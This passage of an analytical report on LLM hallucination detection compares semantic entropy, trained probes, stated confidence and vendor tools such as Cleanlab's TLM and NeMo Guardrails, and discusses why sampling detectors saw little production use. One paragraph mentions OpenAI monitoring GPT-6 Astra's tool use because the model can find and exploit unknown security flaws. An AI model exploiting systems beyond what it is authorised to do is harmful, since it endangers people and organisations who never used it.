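Other recent methods also add little overhead. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) reports its best performance with a check that takes 5.6% as long as the model takes to answer and needs only an ordinary processor. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups related tokens in advance and doesn't need to sample extra answers. Its overhead is 98% lower than that of CCP, an earlier method with similar accuracy.

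### Paying once or paying for every question

The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) rates repeated sampling as medium in cost and methods that require training as high. That ranking makes sense for a small experiment, but repeated sampling can cost more than training for a service that answers millions of questions.

*SpanUQ* drew 20 samples for each of about 20,000 prompts before training its probes, or about 400,000 answers in total. A detector that draws ten samples for every question reaches that total after about 40,000 questions. The break-even point is later than that, because *SpanUQ* also used a language model to compare the claims with the samples, and training each probe took 3 to 9 GPU-hours. A popular chatbot would still reach the break-even point quickly, but a small company's internal tool might never reach it. The developer must also repeat the work for each new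 model.

Training a model to abstain or state its confidence also moves computation from answering to training, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK), their one-step estimate of whether a model knows an answer. The model may still need some extra computation for each answer, such as writing an analysis of its doubts in Damani and colleagues' method, but much less than it would need to generate ten samples. Training the whole model costs more than training a probe, but companies post-train their models anyway and would pay extra only for the part that teaches caution.

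### What companies get for other computing costs

Companies already sell long reasoning, so using 5 or 10 times the computation is not too much for every product. Farquhar and colleagues compare the computation needed for semantic entropy with that needed for chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI also offers gpt-5-thinking-pro, a ChatGPT setting that uses parallel computation on a single request.

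These products are sold as a way to get better answers, whereas a detector often returns no answer. In the two-answer experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the extra computation slightly raised accuracy when the system chose the better of two conflicting answers, but lowered it when the system declined to answer. Customers can easily notice better answers, but the benefit of declining is harder to see because they never encounter the mistakes it prevents.

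OpenAI does pay to monitor GPT-6 Astra's tool use, a check that doesn't improve its answers. But the possible harm is much greater. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. One missed attack could harm many people who never used the model, while a wrong date usually harms the person who asked. OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of monitoring as a multiple of the cost of answering, so the multiple may be far below ten.

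Repeated sampling also prevents fewer errors per check when the model is wrong less often. On SimpleQA, the two-answer check prevented 30 of GPT-5's errors per 100 questions, or about one for every three checks. If a model were wrong on only 5 questions in 100 and the check still removed two-thirds of the errors, preventing one error would take about 30 checks. With ten samples per check, that is 300 extra answers for each error prevented. The check could also withhold some right answers.

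An operator could reduce this cost by sampling only when a cheap score, such as one from a probe, suggests that the answer may be wrong. If a fifth of all questions went to a ten-sample detector, the average question would need two extra answers, which would cost 0.06 cents for the 30-token answers priced above. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave short factual answers unchecked, though it is a good reason not to repeat long reasoning or agent runs ten times.

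## Which errors sampling detectors and trained confidence catch or miss

Sampling extra answers helps detect errors only if the answers disagree when the model is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model's answers are "systematically bad". Sebastian Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

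If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, discrete semantic entropy assigns it a score of 0, the lowest possible. Right answers either tie at 0 or score higher, and those that score higher are ranked as riskier than the wrong answer. If a share z of right answers score 0, the AUROC on these errors is z/2, which is at most 0.5.

### How often models repeat their mistakes

*Too Consistent to Detect* counted self-consistent errors in nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made about as many of these errors as smaller models, or slightly more, but far fewer inconsistent ones, so self-consistent errors were a larger share of their mistakes. The experiment sampled answers with less randomness than many detectors use, which makes repeated answers more likely.

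Other estimates of how common these errors are depend heavily on what counts as a repeat. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B produced identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. The closest evidence for leading models is the two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues, which missed about a third to two-thirds of the errors, depending on the model. With more samples, the models would probably have given different answers in some of these cases.

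Pawar and colleagues report much higher figures. Depending on the dataset, the sampled answers formed a single group on 39% to 99% of the questions where a model hallucinated. The 99% figure comes from summaries of invented financial texts full of similar names and nearby numbers. The software grouped answers by overall similarity, so two answers that differed in one digit could land in the same group. On GPT-5.4's summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, but a version that uses degrees of similarity instead of groups reached 0.75. Some answers in the same group must therefore have had differences that were lost in the grouping. That version didn't help with every model, and scored only 0.47 on GPT-4.1-mini.

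*Too Consistent to Detect* also tested how well detectors find each kind of error. For each combination of four models and two question sets, the experimenters built two tests. The errors were all inconsistent in one test and all self-consistent in the other, and each test had as many right answers as errors. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations. P(True) here means showing the model its answer, without any other samples, and asking whether it is true.

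| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Every method does worse on self-consistent errors, but only semantic entropy drops below chance. The method in the last row uses a second model, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The second model only has to read the first model's answer, so this takes much less compute than sampling. Some of the benefit may come from using a larger model that knows more, but even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model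 raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B's science answers from 0.825 to 0.845.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

The probes in the table were trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so training seems to overcome part of the limit. Yax and colleagues examined what this kind of training teaches a model. Their five datasets consisted of science questions from MMLU-Pro, medical questions from MedMCQA and their own arithmetic problems, some in both four-option and ten-option versions. They split each dataset by topic, so the test questions came from topics the model had not trained on.

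Most of the ten models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. All of them answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, so Yax and colleagues could calculate two quantities from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

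H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has probability 1.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Confidence would differ between these two cases if it followed accuracy, but not if it followed consistency.

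Yax and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights and a numerical output to each model, then trained these to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. They ran the training five times on each dataset. To find out which quantity the trained confidence followed, they subtracted one correlation from another:

$$\Delta r = r(\text{confidence}, \text{accuracy}) - r(\text{confidence}, \text{consistency})$$

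A positive value means that confidence followed accuracy more closely, and a negative value means that it followed consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Average Δr |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident on many questions that it almost always got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

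This difference probably arose because the arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, while a medical specialty can differ a lot from the others. Yax and colleagues checked this on 38,581 test questions by measuring how far each was from the 100 most similar training questions. The farther a question was from them, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy (correlation 0.49).

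They suggest that the models learned two things. Early in training, the models learned to estimate how concentrated their own answers were, which works on any subject. They also learned how well they did on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. Only the second can reveal a consistent error, and it works only on familiar kinds of question.

Confidence that follows consistency is still useful, because a model that strongly prefers one option is usually right. The evidence that models can learn confidence that follows accuracy comes mainly from arithmetic, so it is unclear how similar factual questions would have to be for models to learn this from them.

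It is also unclear whether leading models have the same limit. The experiment used small models, compressed to fit on a single processor. A leading model can reason about its answer before giving its confidence, which might expose a contradiction. Its developer can also train it on a much wider range of questions, leaving fewer subjects far from the training data. Either might weaken the limit, but the experiment tested neither.

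The probe results are somewhat more encouraging. A probe that tracked only consistency should do no better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, but the probes trained on the other question set averaged 0.75. They may have had an advantage because they used the model's activations after it had answered, while the models in the experiment by Yax and colleagues had to predict their accuracy before answering. It may also have helped that trivia and science questions have more in common than arithmetic and medicine do.

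### How post-training makes answers more alike

Sampling detectors depend on a model varying its answers when it is unsure, and pretraining alone seems to produce this behaviour. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures confidence as the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning. In models with only pretraining, this share matched accuracy well across four question sets.

According to the paper, pretraining corrects any mismatch between an answer's probability and its accuracy that is easy for the model to fix. If a model's preferred answers have a probability of 70% but are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the training loss. To do this, the model must predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is hard if it reasons at length first, and probabilities did stop matching accuracy when models wrote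 out their reasoning. The same happened after post-training with reinforcement learning.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured the loss of variety by counting how often all ten sampled answers to a TruthfulQA question fell into a single group. The rate was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. In another series of models, it was 0% after pretraining, 1.5% after training on example responses, and 4.0% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The effect varies widely across models. Tulu 3 was also trained with DPO, but its rate was only 0.5%.

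The share of questions whose sampled answers all fall into one group also depends on how the software groups them. In Liu's largest test, with 790 questions, it was 40% when the software compared pairs of neighbouring words and 79% when it compared overall meaning. More randomness in sampling barely lowered the share, which was still 38% at the highest setting. Semantic entropy can't rank these single-group questions because they all score zero. The entropy of the individual tokens ranked them slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60.

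Li, Dai and Li tried to train models to give more varied answers. They first trained the models on several wordings of each right answer, then used DPO to favour varied lists of answers over repetitive ones. They hoped that a model's answers would differ only in wording if it had learned the fact, and also in content if it hadn't.

The AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over three models and three question sets, rose from 0.71 to 0.76 with both stages. Ordinary fine-tuning on one right answer per question raised it to 0.74, so about half of the gain may not come from variety. On NQ-Open, at a cutoff that accepted 80% of right answers, the share of hallucinations accepted fell from 33.7% with the original model to 19.0% after the first stage.

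Training for variety can make a model less accurate. The first stage reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69.3% to 60.8%, whereas DPO alone left it nearly unchanged at 69.5%. A developer would have to weigh making errors easier to detect against losing correct answers.

### How detectors compare in recent benchmarks

*OpenHalDet*, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The main tests used two Llama models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The detectors all scored the same responses, and the sampling methods all used the same five extra samples. The table shows the AUROC of six of the detectors, averaged over the four models.

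| Detector | Question answering | Mathematics | Code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without training | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

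Semantic entropy did much worse here than the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. The smaller number of samples (five instead of ten), the newer models and the wider range of tasks may each explain part of the gap. SelfCheckGPT did better than semantic entropy with the same samples on three of the four kinds of task, so the method of comparing answers also matters. P(True) beat semantic entropy on all four without any extra samples.

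The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on questions from the same dataset. Nobody had trained these models to state their confidence accurately, so the poor results for stated confidence are weak evidence about how well trained confidence works.

None of the more than 500 figures in the main comparison is below 0.50, although some weak detectors should score below that by chance. Li and colleagues may have reversed scores that ranked answers the wrong way round. If so, the weakest detectors look better than they would in use, because an operator wouldn't know which scores to reverse.

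In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), three of the six detectors tested, including semantic entropy, tended to give right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. The study used four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and 50 questions from each of three domains. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688, followed by agreement among five samples, at 0.638.

These results come from only 600 responses by very small models, so they are weak evidence about larger models. Hallucinations were also 37 times as common in one domain as in another. When a study pools domains this different, a detector can appear much better or worse just because it gives one domain higher scores overall, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within any domain.

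### Answer length and faulty grading

Some of the good results for detectors may come from how researchers graded the answers. Many studies used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and counted answers that scored below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 and counts as wrong, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. A detector that only flags long answers would therefore seem to detect errors well under this grading.

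*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this with answers from a Llama and a Mistral model to three sets of questions. Three people graded 200 of the answers. ROUGE-L scored 0.14 for agreement with their grades and a language model judge scored 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. The sample deliberately included many answers that ROUGE-L and the judge graded differently, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

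Switching from ROUGE-L to the language model judge reduced the AUROC of perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a drop of up to 45.9%, but it divides by the lower figure; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The average AUROC of semantic entropy changed less, from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama. The criticism also applies less to the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, in which GPT-4 graded the answers.

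Answer length predicted errors even with the better grading, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The table shows average AUROC when the prompt included five example answers.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, semantic entropy is only 0.04 better than the length of a single answer, which takes almost no computation to measure. But the study counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector could improve its score by flagging refusals. The link between length and hallucination may also depend on the task. Pawar and colleagues found that length was the strongest signal on SQuAD, where right answers are short phrases, and they warn that this may reflect the format of the questions. A new detector should at least outperform answer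 length before anyone credits it with measuring uncertainty.

### Combining disagreement with token probabilities

A model may give the same wrong answer every time but still be unsure of particular words, such as a year or an amount. Pawar and colleagues therefore combined disagreement between samples with the probabilities of the tokens in them. They tested several ways of doing this on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini):

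- TopK averages the entropy of the likeliest next tokens over all the samples, then adds the variance of the samples' average log probabilities.
- CoCoA multiplies the uncertainty of the returned answer by its average difference in meaning from the samples.
- The gated method uses semantic entropy if the samples form several groups. If they form only one, it uses a classifier trained on the token probabilities.
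- The stacked method trains one classifier on both kinds of signal and uses it for every question.

The table shows GPT-5.4's AUROC averaged over seven datasets. Where a method had several variants, it gives the one with the highest average.

| Method | Needs labelled answers for training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard semantic entropy | No | 0.55 |
| Entropy based on degrees of similarity | No | 0.65 |
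| Gated | Yes | 0.61 |
| CoCoA | No | 0.68 |
| Stacked | Yes | 0.68 |
| TopK | No | 0.69 |

Combining the signals clearly helps on this model, but the best combination is hard to identify. Across all four models, the stacked method led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons, CoCoA in seven and TopK in five. No dataset had more than 200 questions, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

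Some errors escape both signals. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of hallucinations whose samples formed a single group had a lower TopK score than the typical right answer. In these cases the model repeated the same error across samples and gave its words high probabilities.

Disagreement between samples can also cause false alarms when a question has several right answers. For example, the accepted answers to one question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial included 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that has learned this may give a different right answer each time. Token probabilities don't solve this problem, since the probability can also be split among the right answers.

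### Sampling and trained confidence on the same questions

Few studies compare sampling with trained confidence on the same model and questions. Most of those that do train a separate probe rather than training the model to state its own confidence. No study seems to have tested semantic entropy against a model trained to state calibrated confidence, as in the RLCR method of Damani and colleagues.

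Studies disagree on whether sampling detectors or trained probes work better. Semantic entropy beat a trained classifier in the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, but trained probes did better in *Too Consistent to Detect* and *OpenHalDet*. Differences in probe quality probably explain much of the disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues used a simple classifier on the model's final internal state, while *Too Consistent to Detect* used a small neural network on whichever layer worked best.

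The mix of errors matters too. The AUROC on a mixture of errors is roughly the average of the figures for each kind, weighted by how common they are. If a share s of the errors are self-consistent, the averages from *Too Consistent to Detect* give

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{semantic entropy:}\quad & 0.88 - 0.42\,s \\
\text{P(True):}\quad & 0.79 - 0.13\,s \\
\text{probe trained on other questions:}\quad & 0.89 - 0.14\,s
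\end{aligned}
$$

The probe performs best whatever share of the errors are self-consistent, though only barely if that share is small. Semantic entropy samples the model ten times, while P(True) asks it once whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy ranks answers better as long as fewer than about 30% of the errors are self-consistent, and P(True) ranks them better above that. The exact crossover would differ for other models, but if the share of self-consistent errors keeps growing with model size, sampling will become less effective relative to methods that don't depend on disagreement between samples.

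## Why sampling detectors saw limited production use

There seems to be very little good public evidence of who runs sampling-based detectors on real users' questions. Several companies outside the leading AI laboratories have released detectors, and anyone can install one, but that doesn't show production use. Good evidence would be a report from an operator that names the product, explains what happens to a flagged answer and states how many errors the detector caught.

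### Released tools and live use

CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance company, publishes a free package for detecting hallucinations. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an off-the-shelf tool that developers can easily add to an application. According to CVS Health's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, the package includes discrete semantic entropy and several measures based on SelfCheckGPT, and the company released a new version in November 2026. The outline of a conference talk by the company's head of responsible AI research (Bouchard, 2025) lists results on "several use cases", which could be experiments or live products. CVS Health's maintenance of the package is weak evidence that someone there uses it, but no named CVS Health product confirms this.

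The start-up Cleanlab sells a detector called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). According to Cleanlab's documentation, TLM by default samples eight extra answers, measures how much they contradict each other, and prompts the model to assess whether the response is right. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1.

The best testimony of live use comes from a TLM customer. *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) quotes Steven Gawthorpe of Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, as saying that several workflows in which people used to check the model's output "can now be 80% automated". Cleanlab published the quotation to sell the product and gave no error rates from before or after. The quotation also doesn't show that sampling made the automation possible, since TLM's score also uses other signals and its fastest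 setting samples no extra answers.

Cleanlab's own tests, on answers by GPT-4, gave these AUROCs:

| Questions | Probability of the answer | Model rates its own answer | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| School science (ARC) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Elementary mathematics (SVAMP) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

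These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and semantic entropy isn't among the methods it beat. The near-perfect result on GSM8k may come more from the reflection step than from sampling. GPT-4 got fewer than half of those problems right on the first attempt, and a second pass that works through the problem can catch many such errors.

NVIDIA includes a simpler detector in NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit for putting checks around a model. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes the detector as a variation on SelfCheckGPT. By default, it draws two extra responses and asks the model whether they agree with the original. With only two, the check can miss an error that the model often repeats. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer half the time and varies otherwise. If the user gets that answer, both extra responses will repeat it a quarter of the time, and the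 check will pass it. With eight extra responses, all of them would repeat it only 0.4% of the time.

Other companies make these tools available through their own products. NVIDIA supports TLM in NeMo Guardrails, Arize's *UQLM Confidence & Hallucination Risk* describes a connection between UQLM and Arize's monitoring software, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to run NVIDIA's toolkit on Red Hat's platform. But a customer can install NeMo Guardrails to enforce a content policy without turning on the hallucination check.

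Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, come closest to describing a bank's system. Both work at CIBC, a Canadian bank, and they apply their framework to extracting data from loan applications, contracts and statements. One step generates several versions of the output and compares them, to catch mistakes such as a misidentified borrower or an invented amount. They list fewer hallucinations among the benefits but give no measurements, so this reads as a design and not as a record of something the bank runs. (Their bibliography also gives SelfCheckGPT the wrong co-authors and the 2024 *Nature* study the wrong title, which is the kind of error the framework is supposed to catch.)

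Documented live use of sampling detectors is rare. Undocumented use could be much more common, because a bank, hospital or insurer that checks its internal paperwork this way has little reason to announce it. There was also less generative AI output to check in 2024. Athalye and colleagues cite a Gartner poll in which 55% of organizations were experimenting with generative AI and only 10% had put it into production.

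### What each explanation predicts

Six explanations for the rarity seem worth taking seriously. They make different predictions about where detectors should turn up.

| Explanation | Detectors should be common in | Detectors should be rare in |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and delay | Short answers that nobody is waiting for | Live chat and long reasoning |
| Lower accuracy when a system abstains | Internal tools that no leaderboard ranks | Flagship models |
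| Blindness to consistent errors | Models whose mistakes vary | Models that repeat their mistakes |
| Poor fit with long answers and agents | Labels, dates and single facts | Reports and tasks with many steps |
| Thresholds and flags | Teams that already have human reviewers | Consumer chatbots |
| Replacement by training, search and grounding checks | Firms that rent a model and have no documents to check against | Firms that train their own models |

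Berkeley Research Group's workflows process data in bulk and already had human reviewers, and the firm presumably rents its models. This is the best-documented case, but it fits nearly every row, so it does little to show which explanations are right.

### Cost and delay

People who build detectors cite cost and delay more often than any other obstacle. Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify call ten generations per prompt "prohibitively expensive in many practical cases". Pesaranghader and Li describe comparing several answers from a rented model as "costly and latency-bound". CVS Health rates its own sampling methods as high in cost and medium to high in added delay, while its methods that use the token probabilities of one answer add almost no cost or delay.

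None of these sources reports a decision to reject a detector, and Ciosek and colleagues had a reason to stress the expense because they were introducing a cheaper method. Farquhar, who had reason to play down the expense, told The Decoder that where reliability matters "the extra tenth of a penny is worth it". The outlet wondered whether OpenAI or Google, with up to billions of queries a day, would agree. At a billion queries a day, an extra tenth of a US penny per query comes to $1 million a day, which can be a large expense for a company, particularly if the product is free.

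Cleanlab's advice to its own customers is better evidence, because the company had an incentive to recommend sampling wherever it was practical. For real-time applications, Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* recommends either the setting with no extra answers or the one with four, run on a very small model. To save time, Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage* also suggests showing the user the response as the model writes it and adding the score afterwards. This removes the wait, but the user can read a wrong answer before the warning appears.

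Cost is a weaker explanation for companies that run their own models. Entropy probes, which predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity, have been public since 2024 and add almost no computation. OpenAI already reads the internal activity of some models to catch misuse. If cost were the only obstacle, we might expect OpenAI's accounts of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to describe a similar check for invented facts, but they don't. OpenAI may be running one without saying so, but if it isn't, something besides cost must be deterring it.

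### Lower accuracy when the system abstains

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did their work at OpenAI, made the most direct statement from inside a leading laboratory: "Reducing hallucination often means lower accuracy, which impedes adoption." Their two-answer check showed the loss of accuracy on four models. That this impedes adoption is a general claim about incentives, and they don't tie it to a detector that OpenAI or anyone else tried and dropped.

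If they are right, companies should be more willing to use extra samples to choose a better answer than to withhold a bad one. Cleanlab's TLM offers this on its two highest settings, where it drafts four or six candidate answers and returns the one with the best score. Athalye and colleagues report that TLM raised GPT-4's accuracy from 46.5% to 55.6% on GSM8k, but by 0.1 points on TriviaQA.

Benchmark pressure doesn't explain why companies would prefer training to sampling, though it may well discourage caution in general. A model trained to say "I don't know" loses accuracy in the same way as a model whose detector withholds answers. Some companies have accepted that loss, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. A detector that only attached warnings would leave accuracy unchanged.

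### Blindness to consistent errors

The developers of semantic entropy acknowledged this limit. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the 2024 study, Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad "but is confident and systematic". He and his colleagues advised users that the method could help rule out a "careless error", but warned them not to rely on it too much.

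Vendors also seem to have concluded that sampling alone is not enough. Cleanlab adds a reflection step partly to catch responses that look wrong on review, and CVS Health's package can combine sampling with token probabilities and with other models acting as judges. Pesaranghader and Li write that entropy measures "fail completely" on confident hallucinations, and they propose measuring calibration error to address this. That would help a bank discover that its model is generally overconfident, but it wouldn't identify which answer contains a wrong loan amount, because calibration error is measured across a set of answers.

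The blind spot for consistent errors shouldn't stop most operators from using a detector. The two-answer check removed about two-thirds of the errors made by three of the four models, which would help an operator who needs fewer mistakes even if the rest got through. The exception is an operator who might treat a passed check as proof that an answer is correct. If reviewers stop reading the answers the detector approves, the consistent errors will reach customers looking as if they had been verified.

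The timing also weakens this explanation, since most of the evidence that sampling works badly on newer models dates from 2025 and 2026. That evidence could explain why a company would decline to adopt semantic entropy now, but hardly why so few adopted it when the method was new and its published results were strong. I have found no account in which an operator gives consistent errors as the reason for a decision, so the link to adoption remains an inference.

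### Long answers and agents

CVS Health's software checks long text by sampling several complete responses, splitting the original into separate claims, and comparing each claim with every sample. It can then delete low-scoring claims and rebuild the response from the rest. With five samples, checking a 30-claim report requires generating five more reports and making 150 comparisons. CVS Health rates the added delay as high to very high.

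Even with more computing power, a sampling detector can give a true detail a low score when the other samples happen to leave it out, because nothing in them implies it. Deleting such details would make the generated report safer but blander, since the details that every sample includes tend to be the obvious ones.

For agents, Cleanlab suggests scoring either the final response or every output, including each tool call. A person could then approve a doubtful action before the agent takes it. This partly answers the objection that a run that deletes files can't be repeated, because the detector compares proposed actions without carrying them out. But sampling at every step requires many extra model calls, and disagreement between samples is weaker evidence of an error than it is for factual questions. One sample might search the web and another open a file, and both could be sensible first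 steps.

The documented examples fit this explanation fairly well. CIBC's case study covers extracting values from documents, and labelling and data extraction are prominent in Cleanlab's tutorials. But the explanation can't account for the absence of documented detectors in the leading chatbots for short factual questions, whose answers are easy to compare.

### Choosing a threshold and handling a flag

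To use a detector's scores, a team has to decide what counts as too low. Cleanlab typically treats TLM scores below 0.7 as low and scores above 0.9 as high, and says that how to treat scores in between depends on the use. It also warns customers not to compare the size of scores across settings, so a team that switches to a faster setting to save money has to choose its threshold again. Scores can also vary between runs, so an answer near the threshold might pass one day and fail another.

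A low score doesn't always mean a wrong answer. The request may have many good responses, or the model may have correctly answered a kind of question it often gets wrong. Athalye and colleagues report that a team could bring errors on SVAMP close to zero by reviewing about 20% of the answers. Since only eight or nine answers in 100 were wrong, more than half of the reviewed answers would have been right. A team that used to review every answer might welcome that, but a team that reviewed none might find the extra work irritating.

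The operator must then decide how to handle the flagged answers. Cleanlab suggests replacing them with a prepared "I don't know" reply, passing them to a person, or having the system try again. NVIDIA's check returns yes or no, so the developer doesn't have to set a numerical threshold, but still has to choose which questions to check and whether to block a flagged response or add a warning. In NVIDIA's example, the check runs only on questions about people, where the company expects more false statements.

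Sending flagged answers to human reviewers works only on a small scale. If a chatbot answered a billion queries a day and flagged 1% of the answers, people would have to review 10 million answers a day. The chatbot would instead have to abstain, warn the user or retry automatically, and each of these affects the many right answers that a detector flags by mistake.

All this work for adopters is well documented, and Bouchard set aside part of a half-hour talk for choosing thresholds and tuning. But cloud companies sell grounding checks even though these have thresholds too. In *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, NVIDIA found by testing that one grounding model worked best with a cutoff of 0.7. Thresholds therefore make detectors harder to adopt, but they don't explain why sampling detectors in particular would be used less.

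### Replacement by training, search and grounding checks

Grounding checks compare an answer with a source passage, so they don't need extra answers, and they are quick. In NVIDIA's 2023 and 2024 tests, checking one answer took between 23 and 705 milliseconds, depending on the model, with an overall accuracy of 81% to 93%. NVIDIA notes that its sampling check can be used when there are no supporting documents. If most business chatbots answer from a company's own files, fewer of them need that check.

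Cleanlab disputes that grounding is enough. It claims that TLM detects incorrect answers with three times the precision of grounding scores. That figure is the vendor's own, but Cleanlab is right that an answer can match its source and still fail to address the question. Cleanlab also compares the two methods in its list of common questions, which shows that customers see grounding checks as an alternative to TLM.

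Cleanlab's shift toward training data is weak evidence that training replaced detectors. Handshake, a careers network that supplies human experts to AI laboratories, bought the company in January 2026. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) told business customers that Cleanlab would now tackle reliability "upstream", by improving the data that trains leading models. Northcutt doesn't say that Cleanlab is giving up on detectors, and never mentions TLM. Handshake's fast-growing data business would be reason enough for the sale. Northcutt also writes that reliability is still customers' biggest problem with AI, which would be surprising if training had already replaced detection.

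Companies may instead have moved repeated sampling into training, as Meta did when it used repeated samples to find questions that Llama 3 should decline. Users would then see a single response and no detector. Meta's account makes this the form of replacement with the best first-hand evidence, although Meta adopted only repeated sampling, not semantic entropy.

Absorption would also explain where the tools come from. CVS Health, Cleanlab's customers and users of NVIDIA's toolkit mostly work with models trained by others. They can't easily change what a model does when it is unsure, so they check its answers from outside, whereas a laboratory can change the model itself. This is an inference from who builds which tools, but it explains the split between laboratories and other companies better than accuracy or thresholds do.

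### Where the explanations overlap

Detectors would be rare in agents and long reports whether the main obstacle was the compute that sampling requires or a poor fit with those uses. Probes that score individual claims with little compute could help show which explanation is right. If operators start using such probes on long answers, the compute needed for sampling was probably the main obstacle. If they still don't, the harder problem may be deciding what to do about a doubtful claim in a long report.

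Benchmark pressure and the difficulty of handling flagged answers would both lead companies to build consumer chatbots that seldom withhold answers. Whether companies show warnings would distinguish between these explanations. A company that cared only about its accuracy score would have no objection to warnings, which leave accuracy unchanged, but warnings still need a threshold and can annoy users.

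It is harder to determine whether sampling detectors saw limited use because they miss consistent errors or because training replaced them, since training that removes a model's arbitrary mistakes leaves a larger share of consistent ones. A laboratory could find that sampling catches little on its newest model because it had already used sampling to train that model. Outsiders could distinguish this laboratory from one that never tried sampling only if they had an account of how the model was trained.
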